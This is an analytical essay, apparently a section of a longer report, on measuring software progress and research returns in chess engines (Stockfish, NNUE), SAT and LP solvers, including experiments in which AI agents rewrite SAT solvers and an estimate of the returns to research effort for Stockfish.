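CCRL tries to keep computing power roughly constant. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks compared two engines on its single-processor list and found that Stockfish 17 (2024) was rated 950 points above Spike 1.1 (2006). This is 53 points a year, almost the same as SSDF's rate with increasingly fast computers. However, Spike was not the best engine of 2006, so the best available rating rose by less than 950 points.

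### Stockfish on the same hardware

Adam Hair ran 57 versions of Stockfish on the same model of processor, with one minute per side plus a tenth of a second per move. Each version played 100 games against every other. The table gives each year's gain and the average search depth in December, counting both sides' moves.

| Year | Elo gain | Average depth in December |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | | 16.2 |
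| 2013 | 206 | 18.8 |
| 2014 | 104 | 18.7 |
| 2015 | 96 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 96 | 20.2 |

Stockfish improved fastest in 2013, when the project began to use Fishtest, its volunteer testing network. In 2014 and 2015 it gained 200 Elo points without searching any deeper, so the improvement must have come from better scoring of positions or a better choice of which lines to search.

Stockfish's release announcements continue the record. The figure for version 12 comes from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

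| Period | Versions compared | Elo gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 8 and Stockfish 11 | 150 | 47 |
| Jan – Sept 2020 | 11 and Stockfish 12 | about 130 | about 210 |
| Sept 2020 – Feb 2021 | 12 and Stockfish 13 | at least 35 | at least 75 |
| July 2021 – Apr 2022 | 14 and 15 | 36 | 45 |
| Apr 2022 – June 2023 | 15 and 16 | up to 50 | 42 |
| June 2023 – Sept 2024 | 16 and Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | 39 |
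| Sept 2024 – Jan 2026 | 17 and Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 33 |
| Jan – Sept 2026 | 18 and Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | 74 |

These gains are not all on the same scale, because the developers changed their test conditions over the years. Pohl (2026) avoids this problem by independently testing the latest versions on identical laptops, with 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move. Version 16 has a rating of 3,811, version 17 of 3,846, version 18 of 3,875 and version 19 of 3,905. The yearly gain was therefore 29 points between versions 16 and 17, 21 between versions 17 and 18, and 50 between versions 18 and 19. Each rating for the older versions has an error margin of 8 points, so the first two rates may not really differ, but the increase in 2026 is probably real.

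Progress is also uneven within these periods. A participant in the forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020) described an "elo drought" after Stockfish 11, followed by very fast progress. According to *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), the gain over version 17 rose from 32 points to 45 in about a month in late 2025. The network in the next release, version 18, takes threats between pieces as direct inputs, which may explain the jump.

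### How NNUE works

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters in reverse order. Its inputs describe where each piece stands relative to a king. In the first Stockfish version, one input might be "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". Each side has about 41,000 such inputs, from 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece. At most 30 can be true at once, since a full board has 30 pieces besides the kings.

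Each input has a list of 256 learned weights. The first layer adds up the lists for all the inputs that are true. With a full board, this takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each side.

Most moves change little of this sum. If a knight moves to an empty square, one input becomes false and another becomes true. The engine subtracts the first input's list and adds the second's, which takes 512 operations instead of 7,680. A capture requires one more subtraction. Only a king move makes the engine recalculate that side's sum from the start, because all of the side's inputs depend on its king's position.

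The later layers combine the two sides' sums into a single score. They need about 17,000 multiplications per position, but the numbers are small whole numbers, so an ordinary processor can do dozens of these multiplications at once. This is still more work than the handwritten formula required, and the first version of Stockfish with NNUE searched only about half as many positions per second as the version with the formula. It won easily because it scored positions much better.

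The size of the gain depends on the processor. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* (2025) explains that the measured lead over version 11, which has no neural network, grows when more of the volunteers' computers support AVX-512, a set of instructions that process many numbers at once. NNUE therefore ran on existing processors but used some of their features better than the old formulas did.

### Where the jump came from

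The idea came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Kunihito Hoki's shogi program Bonanza, from the 2000s, gave pieces values that depended on the king's position. Yu Nasu developed this into NNUE in 2018, and YaneuraOu, one of the first programs to use it, won the world computer shogi championship in 2019. Hisayori Noda adapted NNUE for Stockfish in early 2020.

Another line of research used much larger networks. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and had beaten Stockfish 8. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, began to reproduce the approach in 2018. Its network needs a graphics processor to run at full strength. Gary Linscott, one of Leela's founders, was also a Stockfish developer and had set up Fishtest.

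Stockfish's first neural network came through shogi, which casts doubt on forum user mclane's view, in the thread *The future of computer chess*, that Stockfish's network is a side effect of Leela. AlphaZero's success probably did make chess programmers more willing to try neural networks, however. Leela contributed directly later, starting with Stockfish 14 in 2021, the first release to benefit from a collaboration between the two teams. The announcement of Stockfish 17 describes Leela's data as "essential" for training.

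Stockfish's developers still did a lot of the work themselves. A test soon after the network arrived measured a gain of 93 points, while version 12 was about 130 points stronger than version 11. The larger figure also includes other improvements made since January and the tuning of the rest of the engine to suit the network.

Training also let engines do some of their computation before the game. The first network learned from millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching several moves ahead, so it could estimate the result of such a search without running it. The training data then grew to billions of positions for version 13, over 100 billion for version 18 and hundreds of billions for version 19. Leela networks scored the positions for versions 18 and 19. Training the 2020 network on the 2026 data and measuring its strength would show how much the newer data contributed.

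The programmer John Kominek notes in the same thread that the Stockfish team develops the engine on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run it on laptops and phones. He thinks the credit cannot be fully divided between hardware and software. The 2020 jump was a real gain on fixed hardware, but it is a poor measure of what Stockfish's own developers achieved with their effort that year, because they received the central idea almost ready to use.

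The network also had more room for improvement than the handwritten rules it replaced. Its lead over them was 93 points in 2020. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the rules, the lead had grown to about 250 points, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*. Some of the increase is misleading, because the developers had stopped improving the rules and had tuned the search for the network, but most of it probably came from better networks and more training data.

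### How much of the gain computing power explains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the world computer championship. On average, the programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, while their computing power grew by 38 percent a year.

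The paper's central finding is that a steady rise in strength required exponential growth in computation. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, so a gain of 484 points would require 100 times the original computation. Differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and the researchers attribute the other 12 percent to factors such as better algorithms.

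The 88 percent figure may overstate how much of the progress hardware caused. Software and hardware improved together, and the calculation has no separate measure of software, so it can credit hardware with gains that came from software. Suppose better software alone added 15 points a year. At the average rate, computing power took about seven years to grow tenfold, and software would have added 107 points in that time. The calculation would include those points in the 242 it credits to hardware.

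Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by citing experiments in which engineers gave the same program more computing power. This has some support in chess, where the Deep Blue team expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, not far below 242. At 200 points, hardware would account for about 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year and software for about 10. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because programmers then spent less on computers and had less reason to check that extra power was worth its cost.

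The sources of progress also changed over the six decades, which the average does not show. Stockfish gained about 100 points a year from 2014 to 2016 on the same processors, so hardware cannot explain that gain. In Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same gain per tenfold increase in computing power (246 points), but computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation.

The contrast between linear gains and exponential computation depends partly on the rating scale. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, notes in *The future of computer chess* that Elo is itself logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. If D is the rating gain and C is the factor by which computation increases, then D = 242·log₁₀(C), and

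score ratio = 10^(D/400) = C^0.605

Ten times the computation multiplies the score ratio by about four. By this measure, chess has ordinary diminishing returns, like those in many economic models.

### Why ratings mislead near the top

Draws compress Elo differences, as the tests with doubled thinking time showed. Suppose an engine wins five games for every one it loses. If 40 percent of the games are draws, it scores 70 percent, an Elo lead of 147 points. If 90 percent are draws, it scores 53 percent, a lead of only 23 points.

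Stockfish's releases may show how more frequent draws can shrink an engine's rating lead even when it remains similarly dominant in decisive pairs of games. Testers usually play each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours, and count which engine did better over the pair. Version 12 won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost against version 11, and version 15 won nine times as many as it lost against version 14. Version 12's lead was about 130 Elo points, but version 15's was only 36. Test conditions may also have differed between the two comparisons.

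Draws also limit how high ratings can go. If Stockfish drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 25 percent, and the perfect player's rating would be only 191 points higher. Kominek explains that engines near this limit make about one mistake in 1,000 moves, so most games end before either side makes a decisive one.

The highest rating a chess engine can reach depends on the starting positions. In Kominek's tests with shuffled pieces, the ratings of five Stockfish versions approached about 4,000 as their computation increased. He thinks a limit of 4,500 is plausible with unbalanced openings and expects the limit to be lower with balanced ones.

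Unbalanced openings give White an advantage that is close to winning. Two equal engines will usually each win as White or draw both games. A stronger engine is more likely to win as White and draw as Black, so a small difference in skill affects more results. In Pohl's 27,000 games, White won 36 percent and Black won 40 games, but 63 percent were still draws. Stockfish's developers stopped running their progress tests with balanced openings in June 2023 because decisive games had become so rare, according to a participant in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*.

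Less balanced openings make differences in strength easier to detect, but gains measured with them are not comparable with older ones. In the fast games between versions 14 and 17, more balanced openings cut version 17's lead by about a third. Stockfish's developers also accept changes partly because those changes do well with the current openings, and they warn that such changes may gain less with others.

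Matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate progress. The two versions evaluate most positions in the same way, so the newer one can repeatedly exploit the few things it does better. Other engines have different weaknesses, and the same improvement may win fewer games against them. The gains measured in Stockfish's own tests from the end of 2012 to 2024, excluding version 14, add up to about 940 points. On CCRL's list, where Stockfish plays many different engines, the entire gain from Spike in 2006 to Stockfish in 2024 is 950 points. Stockfish was already much stronger than Spike in 2012, so the gains from its own tests must be too large on CCRL's scale.

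### Whether ideas are running out

Stockfish gained about 100 points a year from 2014 to 2016, but only 47 points a year in the three years before NNUE. The handwritten scoring rules may have been close to their limit, since replacing them with NNUE then brought a large gain. This evidence is weak, though, because draws became more common over the same years and would have reduced the measured gains anyway.

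Gains since 2020 seem to have slowed mostly because of a limit of the scale. Growth in the efficiency factor has not slowed. The factor doubled every 1.6 years between versions 3 and 13 (2013 to 2021), and every 0.8 to 1.2 years between versions 14 and 17 (2021 to 2024). The comparison is imperfect because the games had different lengths, and near the ceiling even a small improvement in play can be equivalent to several doublings of computation. But if developers had been running out of ideas, the doublings would probably have taken longer.

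The 2026 results also suggest that Stockfish still has room to improve, since it gained rating points faster than in the previous two years, both in its own tests and in Pohl's. But the amount of testing and training also grew, so the faster gains do not show whether each unit of effort still produces as much progress.

The rating scale will eventually stop being useful for measuring progress. Regan reports that nearly everyone believes chess is a draw with perfect play. An engine that never made a losing mistake could gain little more rating from balanced openings, but programmers could still reduce the computation it needs to play equally well.

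## How much research effort went in

Researchers who estimate r for these programs have no record of the hours that went into them, so they count something easier to observe. They can count tests on Fishtest for Stockfish, and published authors, competition entries or companies for SAT and LP. The choice matters because r is a ratio with the growth of research input in the denominator. If research input really grew by 5 percent a year but the count grew by 10 percent, the uncorrected estimate of r is half what it should be.

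### Tests of Stockfish

A developer who wants to change Stockfish submits the change to Fishtest, and volunteers' computers play the new version against the current one. If the new version does well enough, the maintainers add the change. Fishtest keeps a public log of its tests, which gives chess a much more detailed record of effort than SAT or LP has.

However, tests differ greatly in how much computing they need. Between nearly equal engines, each Elo point adds about 0.00144 to the expected score per game. If 40 percent of games are draws, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.39, and the uncertainty in the average after N games is 0.39/√N. For a gain of D points to be twice as large as this uncertainty, the number of games must be about

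N = (540/D)²

Detecting a gain of ten points takes about 2,900 games, a gain of two points about 73,000 and a gain of one point about 290,000. Fishtest reduces the number of games by ending a test early when the result is clear, but small gains still take far more games to detect than large ones. As the remaining improvements get smaller, developers need more computing to find each one, even if the number of tests stays the same.

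A count of tests also gives a new search technique the same weight as a slightly different value for an old parameter. It also depends on how much computer time volunteers donate, which is separate from the programmers' labour. If the number of volunteers doubles and the programmers stay the same, the number of tests may double because the programmers try more variants of each idea. That is a real increase in research input only if progress was held back by a lack of experiments rather than a lack of good ideas.

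Counting contributors has the opposite faults, because it treats someone who corrected one line the same as someone who worked on the engine for ten years, and it omits the donated computing. Neither count includes the work on NNUE by shogi programmers or the games that Leela's volunteers generated, although Stockfish benefited from both.

### Entries to the SAT competitions

Codel and colleagues list three SAT competitions in the 1990s and 23 contests of various kinds from 2002 to 2025. The number of entries depends heavily on what counts as a separate solver. Froleyks and colleagues report that the organisers received 64 submissions to the main track in 2020. Twelve ended up in a separate track with looser rules, four of them because they had produced invalid proofs. The organisers disqualified six more for wrong answers. The other 46 were versions of only 22 solvers.

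The rules also limited each author to four sequential solvers, so a team that became much more productive could not enter many more programs.

In 2025 there were 26 sequential solvers, but many were again closely related. Of the 22 solvers in the organisers' plot of the results, 14 have Kissat or CaDiCaL in their names, so most entries were modified versions of code from one research group. One entry can represent years of work on a new solver or a few weeks of changes to an existing one.

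*LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (机器之心, 2026), a promotional article from a Chinese technology outlet, counts 45 teams in the 2026 competition. This total covers the whole competition, including the new rankings for AI-made solvers, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures.

Froleyks and colleagues write that the SAT competitions have consistently received tens of solvers a year. If the number of entries measured research effort, SAT research would hardly have grown in two decades, and the naive estimate of r would be enormous because its denominator, the growth in effort, would be close to zero. The number of published authors is probably a better measure, but it includes theorists who never work on a solver and leaves out company programmers who never publish.

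### Companies that make LP codes

Most of the fastest LP codes are commercial products, and their makers have little reason to publish how many people work on them or which ideas failed. A count of people who publish on LP therefore misses much of the work that made the codes faster.

The number of products is a cruder measure. Huang and colleagues name five established commercial solvers from Europe and the United States: CPLEX, Gurobi, MOSEK, Knitro and Xpress. They also list five from Chinese companies: COPT from Cardinal Operations (2019), MindOpt from Alibaba (2020), OptVerse from Huawei (2021), LeOPT from Lenovo (2022) and TAYLOR, also from Huawei (2024). By this count, the number of commercial solvers doubled in about five years. The number of developers may have grown by much more or much less, since a new company may start with a few people.

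Even a perfect count of current developers would miss the older work they use. Ralph Gomory published a general method for MILP around 1960 that adds constraints, called cuts, to exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. In 2007 Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off several kinds of cuts in turn to see which mattered most. According to Huang and colleagues, performance fell most without Gomory's cuts, the oldest of them, which were by then more than forty years old.

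### Choosing between the counts

Erdil and colleagues discuss several of these problems in general terms. Progress may come from neighbouring fields or from more computing power for experiments, and a count of researchers includes neither. Spending can also be a misleading measure of effort, because if new companies bid for the same few experienced solver developers, wages rise and spending grows faster than the amount of work.

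Such problems also limit which fields economists can study. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, which has unusually good data. They gave up because they did not know how to add up the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

One could instead choose the input measure that gives the Jones law its best fit. Erdil and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the data should reject λ = 0, the case in which effort makes no difference. They warn that often no available measure passes this test.

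Sharp changes in effort offer a better test, and chess, SAT and LP have each had at least one.

### The opening of Fishtest in 2013

In Hair's tests on identical processors, Stockfish gained about twice as much playing strength in 2013, its first year with Fishtest, as in each of the next three years.

Fishtest could plausibly have caused a gain of this size. By the formula above, a developer who can play 1,000 games cannot reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 17 points. With 20,000 games, the threshold falls below 4 points. Most changes to a strong engine are probably worth only a few points, so developers without Fishtest must have rejected many good changes and accepted some harmful ones.

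The main weakness of this evidence is that Hair's yearly gains begin in 2013. Without Stockfish's earlier rate of improvement on the same scale, we cannot tell how much of the 206 points continued an existing trend. Some of the effort may also have been a response to Stockfish's success, since programmers and volunteers like to join a project that is doing well. That could explain why Fishtest kept growing, but it explains the launch less well, because the launch depended on one developer writing the software.

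If Fishtest caused the fast year, it is unclear whether it added effort or organised it better. A sudden rise in effort would speed up progress for a time. A better way to choose between changes would act more like a rise in θ, the scale constant of the Jones law. It would also produce a fast first year if developers had a backlog of small improvements they could not previously detect.

Counts of Fishtest tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because the counts begin with Fishtest's launch. The launch was the largest change in how people worked on Stockfish, and there are no earlier counts to compare against.

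### The SAT competitions after 2002

The SAT competitions became nearly annual in 2002. If they sped up progress, solvers should have improved faster afterwards. The table compares solvers by how many of the 5,355 anniversary formulas each could solve on the same type of processor.

| Period | Solvers compared | Additional formulas solved | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Grasp and Chaff | 920 | 230 |
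| 2001–2005 | Chaff and SatELite with MiniSat | 883 | 221 |
| 2005–2008 | SatELite with MiniSat and MiniSat | 429 | 143 |
| 2008–2014 | MiniSat and Lingeling | 443 | 74 |
| 2014–2022 | Lingeling and Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | 460 | 58 |

Progress did not accelerate after 2002. It was about as fast in the four years before Chaff as in the four years after, and then it slowed. The remaining formulas are harder, so the later slowdown may be smaller than it looks. But if the competitions had a large effect in their first years, it should still have been visible, because the 2001 solver left two thirds of the collection unsolved.

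The order of events fits the opposite explanation, that progress attracted research effort, at least as well. The two decisive solvers, Grasp and Chaff, came before the 2002 competition. Chaff made SAT solving useful for many more problems, which may have drawn people into the field and made a regular competition worth organising.

The competitions may still have kept progress from slowing further. By 2020 the rules required entrants in the main track to publish their source code, describe their methods and submit 20 new formulas. This lets the next team start from the best existing solver and test it on thousands of public problems. Many entries are based on Kissat, which suggests that teams do build on earlier solvers. Such rules can make each researcher more productive, which a count of researchers would not measure.

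### Chinese LP companies from 2019

The new Chinese solvers caught up quickly. Huang and colleagues report that some of them rank among the best in Mittelmann's tests for simplex, barrier and MILP. Their co-author Wotao Yin works at Alibaba, which makes the MindOpt solver. COPT led the ordinary solvers in Mittelmann's 2025 LP tests, although Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress did not take part.

It is much less clear that these companies made the best available LP code faster than it would otherwise have been. A new company must first reproduce methods its competitors already have, which takes a lot of work without making the fastest code any faster. The largest recent gains came on graphics processors. COPT's developers contributed to those gains, but Google's PDLP and NVIDIA's hardware were also essential.

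The effect would be hard to see even if it existed. Suppose r is 1 (with λ and β both 1), LP codes were improving by 11 percent a year, and research input suddenly doubled and then grew as before. Five years later, the codes would be about 1.4 times as fast as they would have been without the doubling. Mittelmann's best GPU code and best ordinary code differed by nearly as much, and the choice of test problems can easily make a larger difference.

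Companies probably put effort into LP partly because it looked promising. They enter a market when they expect customers, and LP codes were already valuable products by 2019. The timing in this episode is therefore weak evidence for any claim about cause and effect.

### AI agents that rewrite solvers

Language models have recently become a source of research effort for SAT solvers. Early systems let a model rewrite only small parts of the program, mainly the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guide the search. Sun and co-workers' AutoSAT beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 collections of formulas but beat Kissat on only four. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) explains that the strongest solvers were difficult for models to edit because of their size and intricate data structures.

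Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. Their system, SATLUTION, was built mostly at NVIDIA and can edit a whole solver with tens of thousands of lines of code. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote them. The system then checked the new solver's answers and timed it on all 400 formulas from 2024, using 800 computers for roughly an hour.

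SATLUTION ran for 70 cycles. A full timing run in every cycle would have taken about 56,000 computer-hours in total, or more than six years on a single machine. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower than before.

Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which SATLUTION had not used. SATLUTION's three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 331. The gain held on new problems, although the researchers ran this comparison themselves, outside the competition. If they chose the three solvers by their 2025 results, the lead is somewhat inflated.

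Yu and colleagues are only partly right to describe the 2025 winners as designed by humans. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, by Ding, Luo and colleagues, reports that they used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to improve AE-Kissat-MAB. Kissat-public is a better human baseline because it was essentially the 2024 winner, and so roughly the best human-written solver. SATLUTION solved 16 more formulas than Kissat-public, while AE-Kissat-MAB solved three more in the same runs.

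SATLUTION improved quickly in its first five to ten cycles, partly by combining the strengths of its five starting solvers, and then more slowly. It took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas. Each cycle used a similar amount of computing for timing runs, so the falling gains match what the Jones law predicts when β is above zero. But the slowdown may also reflect the early boost from combining existing solvers, an easy gain that could be made only once.

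The agents needed a lot of human help. The researchers wrote the initial rules, the programs that measured speed and much of the checking process. In a trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, seven versions failed and eight became much slower. The agents mostly improved on unsatisfiable formulas when the researchers rewarded the number of formulas solved, then turned to satisfiable ones once the researchers added a score for speed.

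### Specialised solvers for $37 each

A year later, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had agents write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. A family contains problems of the same origin, such as puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard. A solver that recognises such a puzzle doesn't have to search, because it can use the fact that there are more rooks than rows.

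The researchers covered all 189 families in a public database of 31,809 formulas. For each family, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model 80 percent of the formulas to work with and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for three formats in which a solver can prove its answers. In total, the agents wrote more than 5,700 solvers. The language model cost about $25,000, and the tests took over five years of processor time.

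The comparison was with the best of four recent competition winners for each family. The score was the average solving time, with each failure counted as 1,200 seconds, twice the time limit.

| Result on formulas kept for testing | Without the time to check answers | With the time to check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in the score | 12-fold | 5-fold |
| Families where the specialist won | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
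| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |

A full run took an average of an hour and a half and cost $37. Agents submitted their first solver after 28 minutes and about $11, and it was 1.7 times as good as the competition winners. By the end, the average had reached 4.4 times. The 5-fold and 12-fold figures are higher because they use the best of the three runs for each family. The type of problem mattered more than the amount spent. Some families had a shortcut that the agents could find, and others did not.

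The gains held on unseen formulas from the same families, with the typical specialist scoring almost the same on the test formulas as on those it had worked with. But this success can be narrow. In a family of colouring problems, only one test formula had its variables shuffled. The agent had never seen an example of this, and the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solvers. Most specialists do not attempt formulas from other families.

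Results in real software were also weaker. Green and colleagues built specialists for five existing systems that verify circuits or programs, or choose compatible software packages. On new problems, the specialists beat the original tools in two of the five systems. Some of the original tools had advantages the specialists lacked, such as reusing work from earlier calls and not spending time producing proofs.

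A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at the rate Grace measured for SAT solvers from 2007 to 2011. But this gain applies to someone with many problems of one known kind. In the researchers' simulations, writing a specialist solver was the best choice for most families only when the user had more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. For a similar reason, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) calls for testing AI-made solvers on many different workloads.

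Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred early specialists won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean a ranking for satisfiable formulas, because they name satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner. 机器之心 reports that a team from Huawei and a Chinese university won the parallel AI ranking for satisfiable formulas. According to the article, an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best conventional solver to win a prize, but the SAT Competition rules set no such condition for the award to the best AI solver in each track.

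### From SAT to linear arithmetic and chess

*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a similar experiment closer to linear programming. An AI agent wrote a solver, primo*, for problems that combine linear constraints with "and", "or" and "not". The work took about a month and roughly a thousand recorded code changes. Primo* solved more problems than OpenSMT, the winner of the 2026 competition for such problems. The comparison favoured primo* because the researchers had tuned its settings automatically and left OpenSMT's at their defaults. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned from the code of existing solvers during its training.

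SAT suits such agents especially well because a computer can check every answer. It can test a proposed solution against the formula, and a small, trusted program can check a proof that no solution exists. The checker caught a wrong answer from one of Green and colleagues' solvers, which sometimes dropped a minus sign when it read a very long clause and so changed the problem.

An LP answer is also easy to check, since the prices of the limited resources show whether a better plan is possible. Chess has no equivalent check, so an agent that improves Stockfish by two Elo points needs tens of thousands of games to confirm the gain, however quickly it writes the code. Cheap AI labour would therefore probably speed up chess engines less than SAT solvers, unless the computing power available for testing also grew.

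The causal link is clearer for AI agents than for the other episodes, because the researchers know which changes the agents made and measured the solvers before and after. The size of the input is uncertain. Green and colleagues found that their agents selected and combined methods from the published literature rather than inventing new algorithms. The $37 price covers the selection and programming, but not the work of developing those methods over sixty years. As with CPLEX in 1998, counting only the recent effort would overstate the returns.

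## Estimated returns for the Stockfish chess engine

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI used Stockfish's detailed records of effort and progress to estimate r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI puts more weight on this figure than on its estimates for other software because the Stockfish data are better. The estimate is slightly below 1, the threshold that interests AI forecasters, but some reasonable ways of converting Elo points into efficiency put r above 1.

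### Tests and ratings

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. They measured progress with 255 results from the developers' regression tests, which track how much stronger Stockfish has become. The results begin in 2013 and are about two weeks apart on average.

Elo points do not fit the Jones law directly. An engine that gains 50 points every year may be growing in efficiency at a constant percentage rate, but 50 points is a smaller and smaller percentage of its rating. Erdil and colleagues therefore converted a gain of D points into an efficiency factor:

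A = exp(D / 142.987)

Efficiency then doubles with every 99 points, because 142.987 × ln 2 is about 99. A gain of 300 points is roughly an eightfold gain in efficiency.

The conversion comes from the *Useful data* page, where Stockfish's developers report how much an engine gains from a small increase in speed. In games of 60 seconds per side, the engine gained 4.7 points from running 4 percent faster, 12.2 points from 8 percent and 20.9 points from 16 percent. A logarithmic curve fitted to these three results has a constant of 142.987, so the number almost certainly comes from them. The study therefore applies a relationship measured on speedups of at most 16 percent to an engine that, by the same formula, became more than 200 times as efficient.

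### Adding chance to the Jones law

In the exact solution of the Jones law, A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research. Real progress is less regular because a month of tests may turn up several good ideas or none, so Erdil and colleagues needed a version of the law that allows for luck.

In the random version of the Jones law, efficiency changes in steps that occur at the rate A^(−β)·I^λ, where A is efficiency and I is the number of tests. More tests make the steps more frequent, and higher efficiency makes them less frequent. Under the ordinary Jones law, each step raises efficiency by the same percentage. In the random version, the percentage varies from step to step, but it is always drawn from the same probability distribution. A month with many tests contains more steps, so its progress is larger on average and also more variable.

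Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of β and λ that make the whole record most probable. A computer tries many pairs of values. For each pair, it raises each day's test count to the power λ and adds up the results for each interval between two ratings. With λ = 0.392, for example, a day with 200 tests counts 1.31 times as much as a day with 100. The model then gives the probability of the change in efficiency that followed.

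The result also depends on the kind of randomness assumed. The usual choice is the normal distribution, under which very large deviations almost never happen. Stockfish's efficiency typically grew by about 2 percent between ratings, but the introduction of NNUE in August 2020 added 93 Elo points, a 92 percent gain in efficiency by the formula above. A model with normal randomness could fit this jump only by making randomness much larger throughout or by distorting β and λ.

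Erdil and colleagues instead used stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and others in which extreme values are much more common. The sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape of distribution as a single draw, so the same model can cover intervals of a week or a month. The researchers chose the most lopsided members of the family, in which the large jumps all go upwards.

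### The estimates

The standard errors below come from bootstrapping, in which the researchers refitted the model 100 times to variations of the data.

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error | What the best fit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by 28% if the number of tests stays the same |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate by 31% |
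| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling the number of tests eventually multiplies efficiency by 1.77 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the 95 percent range for r is about 0.53 to 1.12, so the data do not rule out a value of 1.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests affects progress by comparing their model with one in which λ is zero, so that progress does not depend on effort. If effort made no difference, data favouring their model this strongly would occur only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). They then fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the record and used them to predict the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 nats, giving the later data a probability about 16 times as high. The researchers consider this evidence weaker than they would like and think a different model or additional controls could overturn it.

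The standard errors may be too small. The estimate of λ is five standard errors above zero, which would normally correspond to a p-value below one in a million, but the reported p-value is 0.004. The standard errors also leave out uncertainty about the model itself. Erdil and colleagues explain that the estimates can change substantially depending on whether random variation in research results is shared by all the research done at one time or is independent for each part.

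Measurement error is another problem. Stockfish's developers warn that chance in the games can lower the measured gain from one regression test to the next, even if the engine has not become weaker. The model has no separate term for such errors, so it counts a false decline as a real loss of efficiency.

### Why the naive estimate is three times as high

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive estimate of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The naive estimate attributes all progress to the growth in tests, although an engine also improves when the number of tests stays constant.

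The table illustrates this with a smoothed version of Stockfish's history. It uses the fitted exponents and ten-year average growth rates, and spreads the 2020 jump over the whole period. The rates are continuous, so 55 percent a year for ten years is a factor of e^5.5, or about 245.

| Year | Tests per day (start = 1) | Efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Efficiency with constant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
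| 0 | 1 | 1 | 164% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 73% | 7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 42 | 43% | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 245 | 30% | 97 |

If the number of tests had not grown, efficiency would still have risen 97-fold. Running ten times as many tests by the end made the engine only about 2.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

The growth rate in the table is falling towards about 19 percent a year (0.825 × 23), the steady rate for this growth in tests. The naive estimate would be correct only once efficiency grew at that rate. The real record also began with unusually fast growth in 2013, possibly because of the launch of Fishtest.

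Erdil and colleagues prove that the naive estimate also works outside steady growth if input keeps rising and λ is large, because the earlier inputs then hardly matter compared with the latest and largest ones. At λ = 0.392, however, a day with ten times as many tests counts only 2.5 times as much, so the early years still contribute a large share of the accumulated research.

### The contrast with US productivity

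For the US economy, the naive estimate of r is close to the fitted value, but the two exponents are almost impossible to separate. Erdil and colleagues fitted a similar model, without jumps, to the data that Bloom and colleagues collected for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which gives a naive r of 0.27, compared with a fitted value of 0.245.

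| | Stockfish | US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| β (standard error) | 0.476 (0.066) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| λ (standard error) | 0.392 (0.079) | 1.33 (0.82) |
| Fitted r | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| Naive r | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| p-value for an effect of input | 0.004 | 0.13 |

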